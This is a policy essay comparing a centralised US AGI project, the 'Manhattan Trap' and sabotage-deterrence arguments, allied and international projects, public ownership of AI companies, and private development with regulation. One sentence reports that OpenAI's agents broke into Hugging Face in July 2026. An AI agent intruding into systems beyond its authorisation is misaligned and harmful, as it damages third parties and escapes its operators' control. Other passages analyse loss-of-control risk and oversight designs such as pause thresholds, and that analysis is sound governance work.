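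This is weak evidence against Aschenbrenner, because he expects the government to do little until it suddenly does a great deal. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quoted his claim that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, which means by June 2026. This forecast of theft is also hard to check, because a competent thief would have kept quiet and the victim might not know.

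He did not foresee how the company heads would react. He treated licensing and safety standards as a distraction from the coming government project, but by November 2026 Amodei wanted a law that would let regulators block a model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Either policy could work with several private developers.

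### Why one project might be easier to stop

Some people favour a single project because they worry that AI could escape human control, a concern that has little to do with beating China. They think fewer developers means fewer chances of a disaster. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of building an uncontrollable system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with the same level of care has a 5% chance. The real difference is probably smaller, because the companies use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

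A pause also needs fewer people to agree if there is only one project. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of stopping when the evidence looks bad, all five stop only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A single project with the same odds stops 80% of the time. Government bureaucracy might also slow the work, which would hurt in a race but help anyone who wants more time.

This argument is strongest when the alternative is several unregulated companies. A regulator with the power to halt training could stop them all at once without owning any of them. If the leaders of a single project refused to stop, no rival company would know enough to show that they were wrong.

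Much would therefore depend on how the project was organised. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but sets out how it could reduce the danger if it did. The project's leaders would have to be willing to give up building AGI quickly if they found they couldn't do so safely.

Her design begins with reports from the technical staff, because they will be the first to see a dangerous capability. They would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list agreed in advance. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every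 fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 10,000-fold increase would trigger 13, 6 and 5 rounds of tests respectively.

Urgent reports would need a faster route. Her precedent is CRITIC, a system that US intelligence agencies adopted in 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also use a formal dissent channel, where a representative would argue for them so they could stay anonymous.

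Three further features would turn this information into decisions:

- **Pause thresholds.** The project would define levels of risk at which development must halt. Reports would begin well below those levels. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and at set checkpoints the team would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.
- **A board with binding authority.** Technical experts would approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. Congress would give the board its powers by law.
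- **Internal audit.** Auditors inside the project would examine how it managed risk. A separate team, with no responsibility for reducing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

This regime is stricter than any that a leading company has voluntarily promised to accept, but its weak point is political. A president who had started the project to beat China might pick compliant experts for the board, or press Congress to change the law when the board said no. The staff who could call a pause would also find it hard to resign and continue their research elsewhere, because they would work in a secure facility for an employer with no domestic competitor.

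### The Manhattan Trap

In their paper, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary, but argue that the same assumptions imply the race would be disastrous.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since the United States would not have a decisive advantage over a country that could still destroy American cities. The second assumption is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without that assumption, China would have no motive to race the United States.

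If both assumptions are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have a reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

1. Its adversaries might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
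2. It might hide its progress. But a project of this size uses too much power, construction and equipment to stay secret for long.
3. China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to avoid the risk of a war. But then the race would be close, and neither side could afford to stop for safety.

The third point is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's case. He wants a lead of many months so that the project can spend some of that time on safety, but a larger lead gives China a stronger motive to attack. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

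The danger of losing control also grows. The consequences would be especially severe with a system that could defeat any army. A sudden jump in capability would leave researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still worked, and a race would push them to take less care. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability of losing control, but they argue that it is higher if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true.

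Even if the project avoided both war and loss of control, it would give a few people in one company or one part of the government an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy could survive this, especially if the system were built in a rushed and secret programme.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, arranged to fit that definition. Each number is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

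| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence.

That low threshold depends on setting the payoff from racing alone and winning at 2. If we call this payoff w, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − w). At w = 9, a state needs 50% confidence that the other will hold back. At 10 or more, it has no reason to hold back however confident it is, and above 10 the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might well prefer winning alone to a treaty, even if its citizens would be safer with the treaty. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is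 largely about how good such a victory would be.

Mistrust can also make a reckless choice look rational. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government thinks a Chinese system would be as bad as losing control of its own, it will build. Restraint looks better only if inspections can bring the chance of a Chinese system below 10%.

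### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the same danger of attack but treats it as a possible source of stability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, wrote the paper. They call their account Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project, and that no state expects a bid to succeed because every state knows this.

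A rival's sabotage might begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these stages clear to one another, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because a huge, conspicuous effort to get there first would provoke such attacks.

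For this deterrent to work, a rival must be able to see a dangerous project in time, damage it badly enough to matter, and accept the risk of retaliation. Timing is the hardest part. Early in a project, the danger may seem too remote to justify an attack. Near the end, the weights may exist in several copies, so destroying one data centre would not destroy them all. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because it threatens punishment after an attack and doesn't depend on catching a weapon before it is finished.

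False alarms are another danger. A company's largest training run might look like a bid for dominance when the company was only training its next commercial model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Such analogies can mislead when applied to sabotage, because a missile launch is a fairly distinct event, while the start of an intelligence explosion could look like ordinary heavy use of a data centre.

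### What a merger would do to racing and security

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from the research group Forethought, finds that merging Western AGI projects would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also reduce racing, and teams inside a single project might still compete with each other. Some competition is useful, because companies publish safety research to look responsible and have an incentive to expose each other's failures.

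A government project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling computing power might extend the lead, giving the West more time to stop near the end of development. But China might respond by merging its own efforts, or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however long their lead.

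It is just as uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. Suppose five companies hold equally good models and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to a thief. The thief then gets at least one model 67% of the time. A single project with the same defences looks much safer, even if its fame makes it a bigger target and doubles the risk to 40%. But the government could also protect the five companies. If it cut the risk at each to 5%, the thief would succeed only 23% of the time, and the five together would be safer than the single project at 40%.

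Forethought adds that how much a merger would protect model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. A single well-guarded project would probably keep the weights from weaker states and criminals, but it might do less to stop China, which has more resources and would try harder. Its best guess is that a single project would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it thinks nobody should be very confident either way.

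### The advocates' replies

Aschenbrenner's main reply would be that the comparison is unrealistic. He thinks no government will leave superintelligence to startups once it understands what they are building, so the real choice is between a project that starts early and one that starts in a panic. Starting early would leave a couple of years to improve security, brief officials and learn to run a merged organisation. Forethought disputes that centralisation is inevitable. If Forethought is right, starting early could create a project that would otherwise never exist.

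A second reply is that most of the Manhattan Trap argument also applies to private companies. If superintelligence would be decisive, China has a reason to fear it whether OpenAI or the Pentagon builds it. A government could at least defend the data centres and negotiate with other states. This seems right, so Katzke and Futerman's argument counts mainly against racing to superintelligence, whoever owns the project. A state project designed to be able to stop would escape part of their criticism. But it would still alarm China, because a government project is more plainly military.

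Aschenbrenner also thinks China will race whatever the United States does, because he expects the Communist Party to notice what AI can do and start a large programme of its own. If he is right, an American project would provoke little additional Chinese effort. The evidence for his prediction is not strong, and Lifland and his co-authors have argued that Chinese progress depends partly on American models that Chinese companies can imitate or steal.

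His final reply is that the winner of the race need not dominate everyone else. He would offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, a share in the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. The precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. But China would have to take the American promise on trust, since it could not enforce it and could no longer deter the United States from using its arsenal.

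### An allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with private companies. Aschenbrenner also wants to involve allies, and cites the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic research. He wants the coalition to win the race, whereas Belfield intends the joint effort to end in agreements with adversaries.

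In Belfield's plan, the partners would first agree on and run a pilot project, then increase their investment according to the results. They would later bring in the remaining Western projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Two other institutions would support the partnership: an international agency to check each country's regulation, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. Chips are a good point of control because few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 suppliers.

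Belfield claims that an allied project could do better on six criteria than one led by a large technology company or a single state. The table gives a reason for and a reason against each claim.

| Criterion | Why an allied project might do better | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Several elected governments would share the decisions | Most of the world would still have no say |
| Security | Training would move to sites with extensive security controls | Spies could try to recruit people in more countries |
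| Safety | The partners would not race each other | They might still race China |
| Not adversarial | The plan includes agreements with adversaries | Those agreements come last |
| Peacefulness | Partners could object to aggressive uses | The United States would lead and might ignore them |
| Resistance to misuse | No single government or company would have sole control | This works only if the partners have a real veto |

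The project's strongest claim is that it would resist misuse, because an American president would find it harder to misuse a system that other governments had to help operate. The claim that it would not be adversarial is the weakest. If superintelligence would be decisive, China would have as much to fear from an American alliance as from America alone, and China would have no agreement to rely on for most of the plan's duration.

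Belfield says the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, which is too slow for anyone who expects AGI by 2030. His plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. If better algorithms made smaller training runs enough, control over chips would matter less.

A fully international project could include China from the start. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how desirable this would be and what the best feasible version might look like. Forethought presents the series as work in progress and does not plan to take most of it further. Shared development would reduce China's motive to attack, but it would also require rival governments to share their most sensitive technology or trust an organisation that might become more powerful than any of them.

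### An internationally verified halt

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. The agreement would require each side to detect cheating, which they think is easier than it sounds because building superintelligence would need huge data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks. In one check Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a secret training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what the chip is doing.

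Arms control often fails because inspections that prove a state has no forbidden weapon may also reveal which weapons it does have. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think superintelligence meets both, because its development would look different from most civilian AI work and nobody yet depends on it.

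That claim looks weaker after the events of 2026. The companies that say they may be approaching superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers, and they use their newest models to speed up their own research. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden project from work on the next commercial product. A limit on all training above a certain size would be easier to check, but it would also stop many harmless models, so each country would give up more.

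Writers also disagree about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think such threats would rarely be necessary, because a state that understood the dangers would not want to restart the race. Their argument depends on the low payoff they assign to winning the race alone. A government that valued victory more highly would keep looking for ways to cheat.

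Political support for an agreement has grown, mostly outside the two governments that matter most. In late November 2026, according to Ya Libnan, Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Such a pact would still need a measurable limit and a way to inspect for compliance.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that even a government AGI project should develop inspection tools, so that its leaders could negotiate a halt if they found that they could not build AGI safely. Those tools would have to cover more than data centres, because inspectors who only count chips could miss progress from better algorithms, and automated research might make that the fastest kind of progress.

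## The case for public ownership of AI companies

Some people want the public to own part or all of the major AI companies because they see AI as a source of wealth and power that a few companies have built from everyone else's work. People who want a government AGI project mostly see it as a weapon. Proposals for public ownership range from a 5% shareholding to confiscation.

### Common knowledge, shared gains and a vote

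One argument for public ownership, made by Senator Bernie Sanders, is that the public supplied the raw material for AI and should therefore share in the wealth. AI companies train their models on billions of books, songs, videos and online conversations. According to the official summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sam Altman has described this material as the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity".

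This shows that the companies may owe a debt, but not that they owe it to American citizens in equal shares. People all over the world produced the material. Writers and artists have the strongest claim, and royalties would repay them more directly than public ownership would. Chips, electricity and engineering also account for much of a model's value, so it is hard to justify a figure such as 50% by appealing to common knowledge alone.

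A second argument is that public ownership would spread the gains from AI. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages, income will move from workers to shareholders, and a public shareholding would give everyone some of it. A tax on profits could do the same, but it collects nothing from a company that makes losses for years, even if the company's value rises sharply. A public shareholding would gain from that rise immediately.

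The third argument is that public ownership would make AI development more democratic. A few executives decide which models to release and how fast to develop the next ones, and most of the people affected have no say. Voters can already influence companies through laws, but ownership would also give the public a say in decisions that no law anticipated, and access to the boardroom where directors discuss them.

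Only this third argument requires voting shares. A fund with non-voting shares could fully satisfy the first two, yet advocates often use all three to support a single scheme.

### Senator Sanders's bill

The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in newly issued shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to a public fund, so an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. If the company later issued shares to an employee or investor, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

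The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. These include developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, as well as data centre operators and makers of AI chips and advanced robots, whose products depend much less on people's books. Companies would have to separate their AI business from any others within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to split from DeepMind. This deadline looks unrealistic, since AT&T had about two years to break itself up in the 1980s. The libertarian magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), that the bill would create an entirely new regulatory regime for the industry.

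A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose the fund's directors. The president would appoint its members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove members only for cause. Both leaders come from the majority party in their chamber, so one party could control every stage of the appointments, even though Sanders calls the lists bipartisan.

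*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. The source of the cash is less clear. Private investors would still own half of each company, so a company would have to pay out 5% of its total value for the fund to receive 5% of its holding. For OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion, that is about $43 billion a year. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. In the early years, most of the money would have to come from profitable companies such as chipmakers, or from selling shares, which would reduce the public's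 voting power.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and President Trump could veto it.

### What half the votes would decide

Suppose an AI company has 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and 100 million founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders hold 1,000 million of the 1,900 million votes, or 53%, which gives them control. After the tax, the fund has 50% of the votes, the founders 26% and the other investors 24%. Suppose the fund also names five of the ten directors, in line with the "equal board seats" in Sanders's plan, as Fortune (2026) described it when he announced it.

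| Decision | Could the public's side block it? | Could the public's side bring it about alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging with a rival | Yes, because it needs a majority of all shares | No |
| Appointing a new chief executive | Yes, if its five directors vote together | No |
| Releasing a new model | Only if the release needs the board's approval | No |
| Pausing a training run | Yes, if the pause needs the board's approval | No, because a five-five vote fails |
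| Limits on a Chinese developer, or one with few sales | No | No |

If the fund held half the board seats, it could block a merger, because a merger needs the board's approval and a tied vote would withhold it. But managers often have the authority to train and release models without asking the board, and the fund's directors would need at least one ally to stop them. Half the seats would therefore be a poor way to give the public "the ability to slow it down", as Sanders wants.

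In practice the fund might have more power than this, because many shareholders don't vote. If a fifth of the other votes weren't cast, the fund would hold 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%. Under common election rules, that could win it every seat on the board. The bill requires the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow. Small shareholders tend to vote less than large investors, so the fund's power would probably grow after a developer listed on the stock market and gained many small shareholders.

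Even a full board could not slow the companies down together. The bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in competing companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. If the commission slowed both OpenAI and Anthropic, either company could argue that it had broken this rule. If it slowed only one, the other would take the lead. The rule addresses American Action Forum's reasonable concern about one owner holding half of every competitor. But for people who fear a race, weaker competition is one of the main attractions of common ownership, and the rule removes most of that benefit.

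### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

OpenAI's idea is much smaller. In early 2025, Altman first suggested giving the government shares, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund". By July it was discussing a version in which each leading American AI company would give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reported that the talks were at an early stage and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

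A 5% holding in OpenAI would have been worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year, each American would get about $6. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the payment would be only about $100. A 5% shareholder also can't block company decisions unless its shares carry special rights, so the plan would give the public a small share of the returns and almost no control.

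Trump's interest in June surprised the companies. He told reporters that he had a meeting scheduled with all the big firms, but NOTUS found that their leaders first heard of it from his remarks, and that Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea. In October he gave TIME magazine a flat no on nationalising the leading AI developers, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

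No deal with either company seems to have followed. The administration has instead bought into other industries. It holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The examples are mostly chipmakers and mining companies. In late November, Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and said it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*.

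Sceptics doubt that OpenAI's offer was generous. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), sees Trump as demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Kalash, who favours small passive stakes, also expects companies to use them as political insurance against harsher regulation. The timing fits this reading. When the 5% plan became public, the government had just lifted export controls on Anthropic's best models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. It owned no share in either company at the time.

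### Public agencies, confiscation and public developers

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for the market to fail before turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies. They argue that a frontier model is expensive to train but loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. A company could therefore be very useful to the public and still never repay its investors. The agencies would publish their models, train them only on properly licensed data and pay staff on civil service scales. Executives and investors would not receive large exit payouts.

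The argument about free competitors also counts against public ownership. If free models are nearly as good, the public would lose less from the companies' collapse and have less need to take them over. The case for rescue is stronger if most of the free models are Chinese, or if their developers might stop giving them away. Anthropic, at least, may also never meet the financial condition, since it was on course for its first profitable quarter when Lichtenberg wrote in June.

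Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies now, without paying their owners. He made this explicit in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), after readers took his October column for a bailout proposal. He had not realised that they would have in mind the French nationalisations of the 1980s, which paid industrialists heavily. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but making a company accept government contracts is very different from taking it over, and a seizure without payment would also face constitutional objections.

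Ackerman distrusts the companies partly because of a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. A fairer question is why a company should help choose the threshold for its own products.

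Charles Jennings, a former head of an AI company, has proposed a national commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over American nuclear work after the Second World War. Researchers at Vanderbilt University instead want the government to build a public AI developer alongside the private companies. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. A public developer would give the government its own experts and give citizens an alternative to commercial models. But it could not stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model, and it could add another competitor to the race if it tried to match the best companies.

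| Proposal | Step on the scale of state control | Shares the returns? | Controls development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% fund | Part ownership | A little | No |
| Trump's possible stakes | Part ownership | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| Senator Sanders's bill | Part ownership, close to a majority | About half | Partly |
| Schneier and Sanders's agencies | Full nationalisation | Through cheap or free public models | Yes, at those two companies |
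| Ackerman's confiscation | Full nationalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Jennings's commission | Full nationalisation, or close to it | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Vanderbilt's public developer | None, because no company changes hands | Through public models | Only of its own models |

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

A government that owned part of an AI company would also regulate it and buy from it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". An agency might go easy on the government's own company in an antitrust case, or buy its models when a competitor's were better.

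The government put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Its holding rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An official considering a rule that would hurt Intel now also has to consider the government's losses.

Kalash's passive fund would probably resolve the conflict between the government's competing roles, especially as he would also rule out any exemption from antitrust or liability law, but it would remove most of the public's control. Senator Sanders wants that control, so his plan leaves the conflict in place. His bill would make commissioners sell any AI shares and publish the fund's votes every quarter, which guards against private corruption but does little about the government's competing roles.

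Such conflicts of interest can arise even when the government owns no shares in a company. In November the White House helped to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after the board dismissed him. The government owned no part of Nvidia, but Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. The White House denied any conflict of interest, saying that outside institutions manage his investments.

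### When a stake becomes a bailout

A government that owns part of a company has a reason to save it. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares the danger to 2008, when governments rescued banks they considered too big to fail. Altman said in 2025 that the market should deal with OpenAI if its bets went wrong, but the company was also asking the White House for loans and loan guarantees for the industry.

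The risk to public money depends on how the government gets its shares. If it buys them, it puts public money into companies that may be losing billions, which Lichtenberg calls "a bailout in a blazer". Under the Sanders bill, the fund pays nothing for its shares, so a crash would destroy only paper gains. The bill also forbids using the fund's money to rescue an AI company. Congress could still use other money for a rescue, and it would face strong pressure to do so if every American had come to expect $1,000 a year from these companies.

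Kalash suggests settling the terms of public support before any crisis. A company that received support would have to place its safety documents with a third party and keep essential public services running if it failed. The government could then protect those services without bailing out the shareholders.

### Whether a public owner would slow down

Using public ownership to slow AI could be difficult because it would give voters a financial interest in AI companies' share prices. If a new safety law cut the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 30%, the annual payment would fall from about $1,030 to $720. Voters would notice losing $310 more readily than a small reduction in the chance of a disaster.

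Supporters can reply that the public would also suffer the disaster, whereas a large private investor's share of the harm would be tiny compared with the value of their shares. The bill's goals for the commission include public safety and financial solvency but not maximising returns, and it protects directors who put those goals ahead of profit. These provisions may make the commissioners more cautious than ordinary investors, but they don't stop Congress, which would decide how to spend the money, from wanting more of it.

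Another answer is to diversify, as Alaska did when it invested its oil revenue in a broad portfolio. An AI fund could gradually sell its AI shares and buy others, so that citizens' payments depended less on the AI industry. But it would lose votes with every share it sold. A public agency like the one Schneier and Sanders propose avoids the problem because it has no share price, although its managers might still want larger budgets and more ambitious models.

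### Whether these proposals need short timelines

None of the main proposals depends on AGI arriving within five years. Senator Sanders's arguments about common knowledge and democratic control would apply to a profitable industry even if it never built AGI. Schneier and Sanders's plan is more likely to be needed if progress disappoints investors. Ackerman quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but Ackerman wants to seize the companies even if such warnings are marketing. A commission like the one for atomic energy makes most sense if AI is unusually dangerous, whether or not the danger is near.

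Short timelines would still affect which proposal is best. If AGI is likely by 2030, a government that plans to buy shares should do so before investors come to expect this too and the price rises. It should also prioritise voting rights over dividends, because the decisions about how to build AGI safely would come before most of the profits.

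## The case for leaving development in private hands

People who want AI development to stay private disagree about how much the government should regulate it. Some trust competition and want few AI-specific rules. Others want strict rules but think a government can enforce them without owning a company or running its own project.

### The market argument

Adam Thierer made the case for competition in a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute. He treats a market as a way of discovering what nobody knows beforehand, such as which designs work and what customers want. Many companies try different answers, and those that guess wrong lose money and have to change. A government that owned the industry would have to choose among companies and designs in advance and would have less reason to notice a bad choice. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's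 leading AI companies. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* compares picking permanent winners now to picking the internet giants of 2026 back in 1996.

Thierer also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing officials once officials decide who prospers. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it, but Kahn concluded that the board was too devoted to existing airlines to be saved, and helped to abolish it. The board never owned an airline, so the example counts at least as much against licensing AI companies as against nationalising them.

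The third argument concerns China. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in a March 2026 column for The Free Press that nationalising AI, or slowing it down, would hand the American lead to competitors. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of the column, he thinks governments lack the ability to develop AI. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and governments have a poor record with advanced software. That record matters less if a government takes over a company that already has working models and experienced staff, though it would still have to keep the staff.

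Cowen also distrusts the American state. In the closing passage, which he reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and gives the Vietnam War as an example. He wants fast private development and careful military procurement, along with some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 1970s. On this view private ownership is partly a check on the government, but it only works if companies can refuse some military work.

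Other writers question the idea of an AI race. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race brings American companies government patronage and lets them present any call for accountability as a threat to the nation. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects to treating AI as a contest that one country wins at another's expense, because AI could support widespread growth. If these critics are right, losing some of the lead would do less harm than Cowen fears, but Thierer's argument about discovery would still hold.

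That argument doesn't cover harms to third parties, because markets correct mistakes that customers notice and would pay to avoid. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the main victim was another company, and OpenAI's customers could have kept using its products without loss. Thierer would leave such harms to generally applicable law.

### The record of the Atomic Energy Commission

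The closest American precedent for a state monopoly on a new technology is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), created in 1946 to take over the plants, laboratories and staff that had produced the atomic bomb. In The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, blames the AEC for holding back civilian nuclear power. He says it put weapons ahead of electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it. He also says that by the 1970s its environmental record had discredited nuclear energy.

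Defenders of the American system start with 1954, when Congress let private companies into the nuclear industry under federal oversight. The National Interest (2025) credits that law with helping the United States to lead safely in civilian and military nuclear technology. The government's full monopoly had lasted eight years. For the next twenty, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both licensed private operators and promoted the industry. In the mid-1970s a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing, and the AEC's other work eventually passed to the Department of Energy.

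Erwin's dates fit badly with the claim that the monopoly crippled nuclear power. He says most of today's American plants were finished in the 15 years after the AEC closed, and that closures have outnumbered openings only since 1990, 36 years after private companies were allowed to enter the industry. He also claims, without evidence, that a greater focus on electricity could have brought its cost close to zero, but most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plants.

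Accidents explain the decline at least as well. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that links the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants. The effect of the accidents is hard to separate from that of rising construction costs, which hurt the industry in the same years. A private utility ran Three Mile Island and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl, so neither private nor state ownership guaranteed safety.

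Part of Erwin's criticism applies to AI. A government that took over AI for security reasons would probably put military work first, as the AEC did, and secrecy would hide some of its mistakes. The takeover would also cause more disruption than the one in 1946, when there was no civilian nuclear industry, because AI companies already have millions of customers. A monopoly on AI would be harder to keep, because a thief can copy model weights, whereas reactor fuel is scarce and difficult to make. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, says the analogy between AI and fission breaks down quickly, though he thinks some institutions that survive from the Manhattan Project could help with AI.

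The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may be the more useful precedent. It let private companies own a dangerous technology while a federal agency decided who could use it and how.

### Audits, incident reports, lawsuits and licences

People who favour regulation want something similar for AI. Illinois, California and the European Union have adopted parts of such a system. Illinois largely copied earlier laws in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so their rules could work as a national standard.

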